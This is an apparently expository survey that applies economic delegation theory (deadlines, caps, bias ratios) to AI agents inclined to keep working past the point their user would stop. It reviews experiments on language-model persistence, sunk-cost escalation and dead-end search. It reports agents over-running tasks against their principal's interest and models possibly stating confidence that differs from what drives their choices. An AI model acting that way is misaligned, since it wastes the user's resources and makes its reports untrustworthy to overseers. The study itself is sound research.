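# Setting cutoffs for AI agents whose bias toward continuing is unknown and changing

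## Delegating a project when the agent's bias is known

In economics, delegation means that one party, the principal, leaves a decision to another, the agent, who knows more about it but does not want quite the same thing. A firm delegates to its research laboratory in this sense, and a funding body delegates to the scientist who holds its grant. A person can also delegate to an AI agent, a language-model system that works through a task in many steps without asking for approval at each one.

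An open-ended project, such as the search for a proof, a drug or a rare software fault, may never succeed, so someone has to decide when to give up. An agent with a continuation bias keeps the project going past the point at which the principal, with the same information, would stop. The principal can protect against this by setting a cutoff, which is any limit that ends the work, such as a deadline, a cap on resources or a rule that the project closes once success has become too unlikely.

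How tight the cutoff should be depends on the size of the agent's bias. Standard economic models treat that size as known and fixed. But anyone who delegates to a trained AI agent has to estimate it, and an estimate that is right for one task may be wrong for the next task or for a new version of the model. Work on unknown bias still builds on the known-bias model, so this section goes through that model step by step to show where the principal needs to know the size of the bias.

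### Limits instead of payments

Much of the economics of conflicting interests is about money. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study a principal who contracts with an agent to work on a project of unknown quality. The principal can't observe the agent's ability or effort, and the agent learns privately how promising the project is. In the version in their slides, *Contracts for Experimentation*, effort costs the agent something in every period and the project can succeed only if the agent works. The concern there is that the agent will do too little. Paying for effort also distorts the stopping date. Moroni (2022), in *Experimentation in organizations*, finds that the principal ends the project inefficiently early to reduce the rents (payments beyond the cost of the work) that keep a team from procrastinating.

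Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that without payments, the principal's contracting problem reduces to choosing a delegation set, the set of actions from which the agent may freely choose. Asking the agent what it knows and promising an action in response to each possible report is equivalent, because the agent will make whichever report leads to the action it likes best, and so in effect chooses from the list of promised actions.

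This second branch fits AI agents better. A deployed language model is not paid a wage that its user could raise or withhold, but the user can limit its time, computing budget and permissions.

### A project that may never succeed

*Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) extends delegation without payments to projects that unfold over time. Its model is a "one-armed bandit", named after the slot machine, in which a player repeatedly chooses between a risky option with unknown odds and a safe one with a known return. The version with simple formulas throughout comes from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004), which applies it to several players who learn from each other. The notation below mostly follows Guo's slides for a talk on the article.

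At every moment, the agent divides one unit of a resource, such as its working time, between the project and the safe alternative. The project is either good or bad. A good project that receives the whole resource produces successes at random at the rate λ. A bad project never produces any, so a single success proves that the project is good. Both parties discount the future at the rate r, and both see how the agent uses the resource and whether it has succeeded. Only the agent knows θ, its initial probability that the project is good, which economists call the agent's type. The principal knows only the distribution of types.

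A success is worth h to a party, and the safe alternative pays s per unit of time; both values can differ between the parties. Guo condenses them into a benefit-cost ratio,

η = (λh − s) / s,

which is the net gain from running a good project divided by the return the party gives up to run it. The agent's η is higher than the principal's. Guo offers several reasons for this: the resources may be costly to the principal, the project may be one of her many responsibilities, or the agent's career may gain from it. The bias ratio β is the agent's η divided by the principal's, and β = 1 means no bias. Both ratios are positive, so if the parties knew whether the project was good they would agree completely on what to do. They disagree only about how much doubt is too much.

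Doubt grows while nothing happens. Over a short interval dt a good project stays silent with probability 1 − λdt and a bad one with certainty, so silence is weak evidence that the project is bad. Bayes' rule turns this into an equation for p, the probability that the project is good:

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p).

The same fact is easier to use in terms of odds. Working full-time for t hours without a success multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(−λt).

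A party acting alone stops when p falls to a threshold p*. At that belief one more instant of work costs exactly what it is worth. Measured in units of the safe return, the instant costs 1 − p(1 + η), the safe return minus the project's average return. Its value is the chance of a success, λp, times the lasting improvement that a success would bring, η/r. Setting the two equal gives

p* = r / (r + (λ + r)η).

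Keller and colleagues obtain the same expression when their game has one player. A higher η lowers the threshold, so the agent tolerates more doubt than the principal does. This is the first point where β must be known, since the principal has to multiply her own η by β to compute the agent's threshold.

### The over-run

The stopping times below, and the gap between them, are worked out here from Guo's formulas. At the threshold the odds equal r/((λ + r)η). The odds start at θ/(1 − θ) and shrink at the rate λ, so a party whose prior is θ stops, if no success has come, after

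τ = (1/λ) ln[ θ/(1 − θ) · (λ + r)η/r ].

The prior and the discount rate enter the two parties' stopping times in the same way, and they cancel when one subtracts the principal's time from the agent's. What remains is the over-run, the extra time for which the agent would continue:

over-run = ln(β)/λ.

Suppose a good project succeeds once an hour on average (λ = 1), with r = 0.1, a principal's η of 1 and a prior of 1/2. The principal stops after ln 11 = 2.40 hours, when her belief has fallen to 1/12. An agent with β = 2 stops after ln 22 = 3.09 hours, at a belief of 1/23. The over-run is 0.69 hours, or about 42 minutes. It would be the same with a prior of 0.3 or 0.9, but it depends on how quickly a good project succeeds. If a good project succeeds only once in a hundred hours on average, the same β leads to an over-run of 69 hours, so a modest bias can waste a lot of time on research where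 breakthroughs are rare.

The subtraction assumes that β is the same for every prior and stays constant while the project runs. It also assumes that the principal would have started the project. In the example, an agent with β = 2 would start projects with priors between 1/23 and 1/12, which the principal would not start, and on those the excess is shorter than 42 minutes.

### One limit for the optimists

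If the principal asks the agent for θ and then applies her own stopping rule, a pessimistic agent gains by posing as a more optimistic one. For example, an agent with β = 2 and a true prior of 1/2 wants the project to run for 3.09 hours. It gets this by reporting a prior of 2/3, because the principal would run a project with that prior for exactly as long. The principal has to design her limits around this incentive.

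Those limits could in principle be elaborate. She might let the project run until the second success, or cut its share of the resource after the first. Guo shows that any such policy matters to the parties only through two numbers: w₁, the discounted share of the resource that the project receives if it is good, and w₀, the share it receives if it is bad. A party's gain over the safe alternative, again in units of the safe return, is

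θη·w₁ − (1 − θ)·w₀.

So the party's choice among policies depends only on the product of η and the odds θ/(1 − θ). A biased agent behaves like an unbiased one whose odds are β times as high, so an observer who sees only stopping times cannot tell bias from optimism.

The best contract turns out to be plain. There is a type θ* such that every agent with a prior up to θ* stops whenever it likes. Agents with higher priors all face the same limit, namely the stopping time that type θ* would pick. Guo defines θ* as the lowest type whose preferred policy is also the one the principal would choose if she knew only that the agent's prior was at least θ*. In terms of odds, and writing m for the average prior among agents at or above θ*, the definition comes to

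β · θ*/(1 − θ*) = m/(1 − m).

The principal needs to know β here to decide where the agent's freedom should end. If priors are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the other numbers are as before, and β = 2, the equation gives θ* = 0.6. This is because agents with priors above 0.6 have an average prior of 0.75, and the odds at 0.75 are 3, twice the odds of 1.5 at 0.6. The common deadline is ln 33, or 3.50 hours. The table gives all times in hours for a project that has had no success.

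| Agent's prior θ | Principal would stop at | Agent would stop at | Work ends under the rule | Excess over principal's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.89 | +0.69 |
| 0.50 | 2.40 | 3.09 | 3.09 | +0.69 |
| 0.60 | 2.80 | 3.50 | 3.50 | +0.69 |
| 0.75 | 3.50 | 4.19 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 4.60 | 5.29 | 3.50 | −1.10 |

Pessimistic agents overrun by the full 42 minutes, and the principal lets them. Above 0.6 the excess shrinks, and above 0.75 it turns negative, so the most promising projects end too soon even by the principal's standard. Guo reports the same general pattern, in which pessimistic types over-experiment and the most optimistic ones under-experiment. The principal accepts both errors because a tighter deadline would cut off more good projects, and a looser one would give more time to agents who already take too much.

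A larger known bias calls for a shorter deadline. With β = 3, the same calculation gives θ* = 0.36 and a deadline of 2.94 hours. When β exceeds 9, the equation has no solution in the range of priors, and the region of free choice disappears. Every agent then gets 2.40 hours, the deadline that suits a project with the average prior of 1/2.

Guo proves the rule optimal under a condition on the distribution of priors, which has density f. For every θ up to θ*,

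β/(β − 1) ≥ (3θ − 1) − θ(1 − θ)·f′(θ)/f(θ).

The condition can fail where the density drops steeply, meaning that slightly more optimistic agents are much rarer. It holds easily when β is close to 1, because the left side is then very large. It also holds in the example, where the left side is 2 and the right side never exceeds 0.8. Checking the condition also requires knowing β.

### A deadline that good news extends

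While the project runs, the principal only has to track a belief that starts at θ* and falls by the equation above for as long as nothing succeeds. The agent may stop at any time, but work must end when this belief reaches the agent's threshold p*. In the example, the belief takes 3.50 hours to fall from 0.6 to 1/23, so the deadline is again 3.50 hours. The starting and final beliefs both depend on β, the first through θ* and the second through the agent's η.

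Only good projects succeed in this version, so a success raises the belief that the project is good to 1 and permanently removes the deadline. Guo also treats the more realistic case in which bad projects sometimes succeed, but at a lower rate. Each success then pushes the deadline back by an amount given by Bayes' rule. If good projects succeed once an hour and bad ones once every four hours, a success multiplies the odds that the project is good by 4. It would take 1.85 hours without another success to undo that increase, so each success extends the deadline by 1.85 hours. Guo calls this a sliding deadline and illustrates it with Google Wave, a well-funded product that Google cancelled in August 2010 after it missed a goal set by the company's executives.

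A principal who sets a deadline can usually extend it, so it matters whether she would want to. Guo proves that the rule is time-consistent, meaning that at every point the principal still finds it best to follow it. Before the deadline, she has a reason to leave the agent alone, because she can infer something about its prior from the fact that it is still working. At 2.40 hours in the example, every agent with a prior below 1/3 has already stopped. Those that remain have an average prior of 0.62, and after the silence so far the principal gives their project a 13 per cent chance of being good, well above her threshold of 8.3 per cent. As the deadline nears, her estimate falls, reaching the threshold at 3.50 hours. From that point the remaining agents would all carry on for a while, so she learns nothing more about their priors by watching them continue and has no reason to grant extra time.

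Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, explain why the direction of the bias matters. When an agent biased toward delay finally stops, the principal learns that she would have liked to stop earlier, but the best she can still do is stop at once. When an agent biased toward stopping early wants to stop, she learns that the project deserves more time, which she can still impose. The optimal rule for such an agent therefore requires a principal who can commit to it in advance.

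Inferring that an agent still at work is fairly optimistic again requires knowing the agent's bias, β. A principal who does not know β cannot tell which priors would have led an agent to stop by 2.40 hours, and an agent still working then may be strongly biased instead of well informed.

Guo's principal also sees every success and every use of the resource, and the agent's only private information is the prior it began with. Escobar and Zhang (2021), in *Delegating learning*, study a biased agent who starts out knowing no more than the principal and learns privately while working. This is closer to the case of an AI agent whose intermediate results the user cannot readily judge. The sliding deadline does not automatically carry over to that case, because the user may not be able to tell which successes should extend it.

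### The one-decision model

The over-run has the same length whatever the prior, so when there is a single deadline to set, the agent wants it later than the principal does by a constant amount. An older, simpler model has the same form, and much of the work on unknown or varying bias uses it.

The model goes back to Bengt Holmström, and Melumad and Shibano later solved it in greater generality. Hörner and Skrzypacz give its simplest case. A state x lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the agent observes it. The principal wants an action y equal to x and loses (y − x)². The agent wants y to equal x + b, where b is a known positive shift, and loses (y − x − b)². Neither can pay the other. The principal does best by letting the agent choose any action up to a cap of 1 − b.

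The cap comes from the same reasoning as θ*. Under a cap c, the agent chooses c in every state above c − b. The average of those states is (c − b + 1)/2, and the principal wants the cap to equal that average, which gives c = 1 − b. With b = 1/4, the cap is 3/4. The agent takes its favourite action in states below 1/2 and takes 3/4 in higher states. In states above 3/4, this action is lower than even the principal would like. The principal's average loss is 1/24, compared with 1/16 if the agent were free and 1/12 if she fixed the action at 1/2 herself. Here b corresponds to β, and the principal must know it to set the cap.

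*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that, in this uniform case, a principal gains nothing by delegating a single decision when the shift is 1/2 or more, and the delegation set shrinks to one action. This corresponds to β passing 9 in the earlier example, when everyone receives the same deadline.

To translate one model into the other, read x as the principal's preferred stopping time, y as the actual one and b as ln(β)/λ. The delegation sets then have the same shape. The payoffs do not match, and the difference is large enough to matter for any calculation of what a bad deadline costs. In Guo's model the principal's gain from a project that stops at time T without a success is

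θη(1 − e^(−(λ + r)T)) − (1 − θ)(1 − e^(−rT)),

which is not a quadratic function of T. With the numbers used above and a prior of 1/2, running 42 minutes too long costs the principal 2.0 per cent of the project's value to her. Stopping 42 minutes too soon costs 3.5 per cent. Squared distance would make the two errors equally bad. It would also make the loss grow without limit as the agent runs on, whereas in this example an agent that never stops brings the project's value down to zero and no further. The cost of a given over-run varies with the prior too: at a prior of 0.9 the same 42 minutes cost the principal about a sixth of what they cost at 1/2, in part because a project that promising has probably succeeded before the extra time begins.

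*Random Cap* (2026), a paper on delegation under uncertainty about the state, treats quadratic loss mainly as a mathematical convenience and the constant shift as the more serious restriction. That restriction can be relaxed by letting the shift be a constant plus a multiple of the state, a case that *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also works through. Melumad and Shibano found that a simple range of permitted actions remains best unless the shift responds too strongly to the state, in which case the principal should offer only two actions. For stopping times, the shift is constant only if β is the same for every prior, so the constant-shift model does not cover an agent whose bias grows with its optimism about a project.

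## What a continuation bias is, and why stopping times alone do not reveal it

The benchmark for a continuation bias is an imagined principal who has seen the same files and failed attempts as the agent and drawn the right conclusions from them. The real principal usually knows less, so the time at which she would have stopped is the wrong benchmark. If the agent gives up on an unsuccessful project at time T, and the fully informed principal would give up at T°, the over-run is T − T°. A single late stop may be chance, so the bias has to be judged over many projects.

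"Information" here means evidence, not belief. Suppose an agent puts a project's chances at two in three when the evidence supports one in two. A principal who adopted that belief would run the project for as long as the agent does, so comparing the two would, by definition, show no bias. Guo's model avoids this problem because its agent always starts with a correct prior. A language model's confidence can be wrong, so the benchmark has to be what the evidence supports. The bias ratio β covers only differences in what the two parties want, so an agent with β = 1 can still run a project too long because it is mistaken about the project's chances.

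### Preferences, errors and habits

In the earlier example, where a good project succeeds once an hour on average, the principal gives up after 2.40 hours if the prior is 1/2. Every agent in the table below gives up on that project at 3.09 hours, each for a different reason. The last three columns show how many hours past the principal's stopping time the agent would continue on projects with other priors because of the same fault.

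| Reason for the late stop | Kind | Size of the fault | Over-run at prior 0.1 | At prior 0.5 | At prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvalues success | Preference | Values a success 1.5 times as highly as the principal | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Undervalues cost | Preference | Counts two-thirds of the cost | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Over-optimistic prior | Error | Starts with twice the correct odds | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
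| Slow updating | Error | Lowers its odds at 78% of the correct speed | 0.06 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| Failure to notice | Error | Takes 42 minutes to register that nothing is working | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Habit or instruction | Neither | Never stops before 3.09 hours | 2.89 | 0.69 | 0 |

An agent that overvalues success would continue even if it knew the exact odds, so the principal has to limit it. An agent that misjudges the odds shares the principal's goals, and better information or calibration would help both of them. A third kind of agent continues out of habit, and may take the next step even when it rates the project as hopeless. A model rewarded in training only for finished tasks could plausibly acquire this habit, and a line in its instructions could have the same effect.

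The cause of the bias may not matter much for a single kind of task, because Guo's rule for β = 2 works just as well for an agent that always doubles the odds. It matters when the principal wants to correct the bias or move the agent to other work. On a project with a prior of 0.9, for example, the slow updater overruns by 80 minutes, while the agent with a fixed minimum doesn't overrun.

The opposite of each of these faults can make an agent stop too early. It may care too little about success, start out too pessimistic, read too much into a few failures or have a habit of stopping early. With β = 1/2 it would stop at 1.70 hours, 42 minutes too soon, and a deadline would not help because it can only shorten the work.

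People seem to err in this direction, at least in the laboratory. In *Exploration versus exploitation*, Hudja and Woods (2024) had subjects play the one-player bandit that Guo's model builds on. The subjects typically explored less than the theory predicts and responded too weakly to the prior and to the value of the safe option.

Why they stopped early has been harder to settle. A 2020 working paper by the same authors, which Woods summarises in his *List of Experimental Economics Papers*, reported support for risk aversion, slow updating and distorted probabilities. Slow updating on its own would have made people stop late, so something else had to outweigh it. Hudja's thesis, *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, says risk aversion appears to have contributed. By 2024 the same authors had concluded that risk aversion was not the cause and pointed to incorrect beliefs about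 exploration, so their preferred explanation for the same early stopping had changed from a preference to an error.

### One stopping time, many agents

In Guo's model, bias and optimism have the same effect on choices, so these three agents all stop at 2.40 hours: an unbiased agent with a prior of 1/2, one with β = 2 and a prior of 1/3, and one with β = 3 and a prior of 1/4. The principal is content with the first agent's stopping time, but she would want the second to stop at 1.70 hours and the third at 1.30. Offering the agents a wider choice of policies doesn't help her tell them apart, because all three rank every possible policy in the same order.

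This is a case of a problem that decision theorists have known about for decades. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets it out formally. Take an agent that assigns probability μ(s) to each state of the world s and values outcomes there by a utility function u_s. Replace its beliefs with any others, μ̃(s), that also give every state some probability, and rescale its utilities to

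ũ_s = (μ(s)/μ̃(s)) · u_s.

If payoffs are rescaled to offset a change in the prior, every option keeps the same expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices. In the example, moving the prior probability of the good state from 1/2 to 1/3 means multiplying payoffs in the good state by 1.5 and payoffs in the bad state by 0.75. This doubles payoffs in the good state relative to those in the bad state, which is the same as setting β = 2.

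Tsakas illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 90 per cent. If it is worth twice as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, the same indifference implies 82 per cent. The usual solution is to assume that money is worth the same in both cases. For a delegated project, the matching assumption would be that the agent values success at its stated price, but the principal doesn't know whether it does.

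Preferences are even harder to infer if the agent may reason badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour cannot be split uniquely into a goal and a method of pursuing it. Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since acting on some simple explanations would still lead to very bad decisions. The result already covers behaviour in every environment, so watching the agent on more projects won't help without some outside assumption. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) starts by assuming that someone who knows an agent's behaviour and how it departs from rationality can deduce its preferences. This suggests that a principal could measure the agent's errors separately and attribute what remains to its preferences.

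### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct extra data are the agent's own estimates of its chance of success, on tasks where the principal knows the correct estimates. Suppose three of the agents that stop at 3.09 hours when the true prior is 1/2 report honestly. The one with β = 2 starts at 50 per cent and stops at 4 per cent, which is too low a threshold. The over-optimistic one starts at 67 per cent and stops at 8 per cent, the principal's threshold. The slow updater also stops at 8 per cent, but starts at 50 per cent. Reports at the start and end are therefore enough to tell the three apart.

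In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested decisions to start a task in this way. They offered language models a series of contracts to write Python functions, paying one dollar for correct code and charging one dollar for incorrect code. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. For most of the models, the researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, mixed so that accepting every contract would break even on average.

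The models' decisions closely followed a threshold on their stated confidence. At that threshold p a model with wealth w is indifferent, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w),

and a series of thresholds traces out its utility function u. A threshold of 0.6, for instance, would mean that losing a dollar weighs 1.5 times as much as gaining one. Every model turned out to be averse to risk, which should have made it decline more often. Barkan and colleagues therefore trace the poor decisions to inflated estimates of success. In the terms of the table, that is an error and not a preference.

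This result is less trustworthy if the models' stated confidence differs from whatever guides their decisions. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that it may differ, and answer that stated confidence predicts the decisions well. But a model that had accurate private estimates and overstated them all in the same way would be just as predictable, and its true threshold would be lower than the apparent one. The prompt also told the models to decline any contract on which they weren't confident, so some of the measured caution may come from that instruction.

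A continuation test also needs a choice in the middle of the task. In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models for an estimate after every tool call on software tasks, but did not charge them for further steps. Charging for each step would turn that experiment into a test of when a model gives up.

Falling confidence during a run isn't always a sign of learning, either. It may fall just because long runs usually end badly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the effect of a run's length from the difficulty of the task and from foresight about the particular attempt. After training, its agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, so it had a useful prior but updated it poorly.

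Changing the stakes can show whether an agent over-runs because of its preferences or its optimism, without asking it anything. If success becomes more valuable and raises the principal's benefit-cost ratio η from 1 to 4, an agent that values success 1.5 times as highly as she does has an η of 6.5, and its over-run shrinks from 42 minutes to 29. If her η falls to 0.25, the over-run grows to 75 minutes. An optimistic agent that doubles the odds over-runs by 42 minutes at any stakes. The test assumes that the agent exaggerates by a constant factor and that it takes the stakes seriously. The second assumption is not safe for a language model, because the model doesn't have to pay a price written into its prompt. The test also can't distinguish an agent that overvalues success from one that undervalues cost, since only the ratio of the two affects the agent's choices.

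The principal can detect a habit by changing something that should not affect when the agent stops. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a source of information that kept failing and a budget of either 8 or 16 actions. An agent that stops because the source is useless should stop at about the same point under both budgets. But when agents were told their budget, they stopped near the limit in both cases. On several models, telling them the budget worked at least as well as an enforced stopping rule, so success rates alone would not have shown that the agents were stopping because of the budget. The experiments mostly used small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents could often judge a result useless and still query the source again, and better calibration would not be enough to correct an agent that does this.

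A test set also has to include projects worth continuing, because an agent that always gave up at once would score perfectly on a set of hopeless ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) deals with this by pairing each task on which the agent should act with a version on which it should hold back. Across 17 models, average accuracy was 80.6 per cent when the agent should act and 59.1 per cent when it should hold back.

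If the principal distrusts the agent's reports, she can try to infer its beliefs from bets on something it has no stake in, which Tsakas calls a proxy. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two pools a research problem comes from, and solvable problems are more common in pool A. Once it is settled whether the problem is solvable, the agent has no reason to care which pool it came from, so its bets on the pool reveal its beliefs without distortion. If those bets imply a 60 per cent chance of pool A for a solvable problem and 30 per cent for an unsolvable one, then, since the overall chance of pool A is 50 per cent, the agent must put the chance of solvability at (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.6 − 0.3), or two in three. Someone must eventually find out which problems were solvable, so this method is again limited to tasks with known answers.

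*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that we can also recover an agent's beliefs and preferences from how often it makes each choice under two treatments, one more informative than the other. Tsakas cautions that this might take a large dataset. That is less of a problem with a language model, which can face the same decision thousands of times without remembering the previous trials.

### Constant and proportional over-runs

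A constant β adds the same time, ln(β)/λ, to every project of the same kind, but slow updating adds more time to projects that should run longer. Suppose an agent has the right prior and the right threshold but lowers its odds at a fraction κ of the correct speed. It reaches the threshold at T°/κ, so an agent with κ = 0.8 over-runs by 25 per cent of the proper run length. For priors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the over-run is 3, 36 and 69 minutes. Taking a fixed 42 minutes off the agent's requests for time would cut short the least promising projects and leave much of the excess in the most promising ones.

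An agent may have both faults. It then stops at

T = (T° + ln(β)/λ) / κ.

If the principal plots actual stopping times against correct ones for tasks with the same λ but different priors, the points lie on a straight line. The slope is 1/κ, and the intercept gives β once κ is known. An agent that doubles the odds produces the same intercept as one with β = 2, so the plot can distinguish slow updating from the other faults but not optimism from preference.

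The plot also relies on the agent taking the stated prior at face value, which Hudja and Woods's subjects did not fully do. An agent that updates at 80 per cent of the correct speed and also counts only 80 per cent of the logarithm of the prior odds would over-run by 36 minutes at every prior, because the two errors cancel in the slope. It would look exactly like an agent with β = 1.82, although its preferences have no bias. Varying the stakes while holding the prior fixed would expose the slow updating. Stating the prior also matters. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) warns that if the experimenter doesn't disclose it, the subject will supply one that the experimenter cannot see.

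### Fixed, variable and moving biases

A principal may be ignorant of the bias in three ways. In the simplest case, β is a fixed number that she doesn't know. Each new observation helps, so she can start with a cautious cutoff and refine it as she learns more. In the second case, the bias is a function β(x) of the task and setting x. More data from one setting will improve her estimate for that setting but tell her little about others, so she has to measure the bias where she will use the agent or choose limits that tolerate a range of values. In the third case, the bias β_t drifts over time t. Old measurements become less useful, so she has to keep measuring and decide how quickly to discard old ones.

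People's biases vary with context. According to the survey by Hudja and Woods, subjects tend to explore too little when they have one unknown option and a safe alternative, and too much when they have several unknown options. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for a similar bias, escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Acting alone, the model withdrew from failure, giving a division it had backed earlier an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million if the results were bad and $14.41 million if they were good. When two copies of the model deliberated as equals, they escalated in 99.2 per cent of runs, compared with 46.2 per cent when one copy advised the other.

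Another scenario in that study is harder to interpret. The model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades and whose stock options depended on it, and it gave that division 69 per cent of the money on average. An executive with those interests might do this even after judging the division's prospects correctly, so the prompt may have produced a preference rather than the error the study was looking for. The results also come from one model, so they show that context can matter a great deal, but not how much it matters for other models.

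A principal who doesn't record the context can mistake variation between tasks for drift in the agent. Suppose an agent has β = 1 on half of its tasks and β = 4 on the other half. With λ = 1, it over-runs by zero minutes on the first half and 83 minutes on the second, for an average of 42. If the second kind of task grows to three-quarters of the work, the average rises to 62 minutes although the agent hasn't changed. Running a fixed set of tasks at intervals would show whether the agent or the work had changed.

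### Two hard cases

Some users tell an agent to keep going until the task is done. If the agent obeys on a hopeless project, whether it is biased depends, by the definition, on what the principal would do if she had the agent's information. If she would still want the work to continue, perhaps because she needs an exhaustive search, there is no over-run. If she wrote the instruction with ordinary tasks in mind and would stop at once on seeing the log, the agent has over-run because of her own instruction. This bias varies with context, but she controls that context, and rewriting the instruction may be easier than measuring β. If a developer put the instruction into the agent's standing instructions without the user's knowledge, the bias is relative to the user, because the project and budget are hers.

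In the other case, the agent continues because it correctly judges the project to be more promising than the principal can tell. Suppose it knows that the prior is 0.9, while she knows only the average and would assume 1/2. The agent works for 4.60 hours and she would have stopped at 2.40, but the over-run is zero because she would also have chosen 4.60 with the agent's information. If she enforced her own stopping time, she would lose 5 per cent of the project's value. An agent with a prior of 1/2 and β = 9 also works for 4.60 hours, so the stopping time alone cannot distinguish the two. With that second agent, she loses 13 per cent of the project's value to the extra time.

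The principal can tell these two agents apart by letting projects run on and counting the late successes. Of the well-informed agent's projects that have produced nothing by 2.40 hours, 40 per cent will succeed before it gives up at 4.60 hours, compared with 7 per cent of the biased agent's. From this count she can judge whether the extra time is worthwhile, but not whether the biased agent wants success too much or expects it too often. If even a good project takes years to succeed, she can't collect these results quickly enough for them to be useful, and has to infer the bias from shorter tasks with known answers.

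## How long language-model agents persist, and what changes it

Measuring a continuation bias requires knowing when the agent should have stopped. Most experiments on persistence in language models lack such a benchmark, and the few that have one differ on the direction of the bias. Models, including GPT-5, have both kept to a hopeless course and stopped with the work half done.

### Money already spent

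Barkett and colleagues tested o4-mini with a business case that psychologists have used since the 1970s to study escalation of commitment. In the first of their four studies, the model played a finance executive at a company with two divisions, one of which had received $10 million for research. The model learned how that division had done over the next five years and then split another $20 million between the two. In half of the 2,000 runs, the model had chosen which division got the original $10 million, and in the other half a predecessor had.

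People tend to put the most money into a failing division when they picked it themselves. The model instead gave slightly less on average to a failing division it had chosen ($4.65 million) than to one the predecessor had chosen ($5.18 million). In the 500 runs where the model's own choice had failed, it never gave that division more than $8 million, less than half the money.

In the second study, which had another 2,000 runs, the model acted as an adviser. When results had been bad and an executive proposed reinvesting in the same division, the model supported him in none of 500 runs. The study's other percentages are hard to interpret, because the text sometimes describes them as support for the executive's plan and sometimes as support for reinvesting.

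Escalation appeared in the third study, in which two copies of the model discussed a failed division over three rounds of messages. Across 500 runs, the reported escalation rates were 99.2 per cent for two equals and 46.2 per cent for an executive with an adviser. These rates deserve less trust than the results for a single model. The paper gives the average share of the money that went to the consumer division as 0.992 in one group, 0.462 in the other and 0.487 overall, but the groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should have been about 0.73. The two group averages are also identical to the escalation rates, so they may be a copying error. Discussion between equals may well increase escalation, but this experiment doesn't establish by how much.

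In the fourth study, the model played the executive with a personal stake in the failing division, and it gave that division at least 60 per cent of the money in 97 per cent of 2,000 runs. The study had no comparison group without the personal story, so it can't show how much the story affected the allocations.

Comparing an agent's own past choices with inherited ones isolates one kind of error, attachment to a past decision, because the division's prospects are the same in both cases. The comparison doesn't measure a continuation bias, since nobody worked out the right way to split the $20 million.

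Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for the same sunk-cost error. Bose asked the model whether to continue a project, with and without a sentence about what had already been invested in it. The test covered 12 combinations of scenario, assigned personality and whether the prompt named the psychological effect, with 160 responses for each. The extra sentence never changed the rate of continuing by more than two percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. Bose also cites Pagliaro's tests of eight models, which found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects.

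But these scenarios stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, so the model had little to judge. Answers to questionnaires can also depend on cues about what result the experimenter wants. In another of Bose's experiments, naming the study in the prompt raised the same model's conformity with a wrong majority from 0 to 83 per cent, but naming the sunk-cost study had no such effect.

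### Dead ends in the agent's own record

A working agent sees its past effort as a record of searches, results and failed attempts, not as a one-sentence description, and it chooses its next step with that record in view. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether such a record keeps agents following a trail that leads nowhere. They built small collections of fictional documents in which one trail of four documents led to the answer and another was useless. In some runs, they filled the agent's history with ten searches along the useless trail before it began. In other runs, they used ten searches through irrelevant documents, with the same structure and nearly the same length. The agent then had 12 calls of its own, and they counted a change of strategy if at least one search returned mostly documents from the right trail.

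Eight of the nine models changed strategy less often after the dead-end history than after the neutral one. For seven, the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. For Qwen3-Next, the rate fell by 63.5 points, from 87 per cent of runs after the neutral history to 23.5 per cent after the dead end. Without a history, Qwen3-Next changed strategy in every run. MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference between the two histories.

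The design separates the effect of failed work from that of a longer context. Length alone made no difference to eight of the nine models, but the documents typically had fewer than 20 words, so these histories were much shorter than the record of a long research project. Describing the earlier work in the prompt as the agent's own rather than another assistant's also made no detectable difference. That fits the result for o4-mini and suggests that agents keep pursuing dead ends for some reason other than loyalty to their own decisions.

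One reason may be that the prompt told the agent to continue from where it had left off, which an agent could take as an instruction to stay on the trail. In a smaller test, Xiao and Yu manipulated the early search results so that the agents reached the dead end on their own. Many runs ended before the agent made an ordinary search, but most agents that got that far did switch. The experiment has a benchmark because only one trail led to the answer, but it measures reluctance to change direction rather than reluctance to quit.

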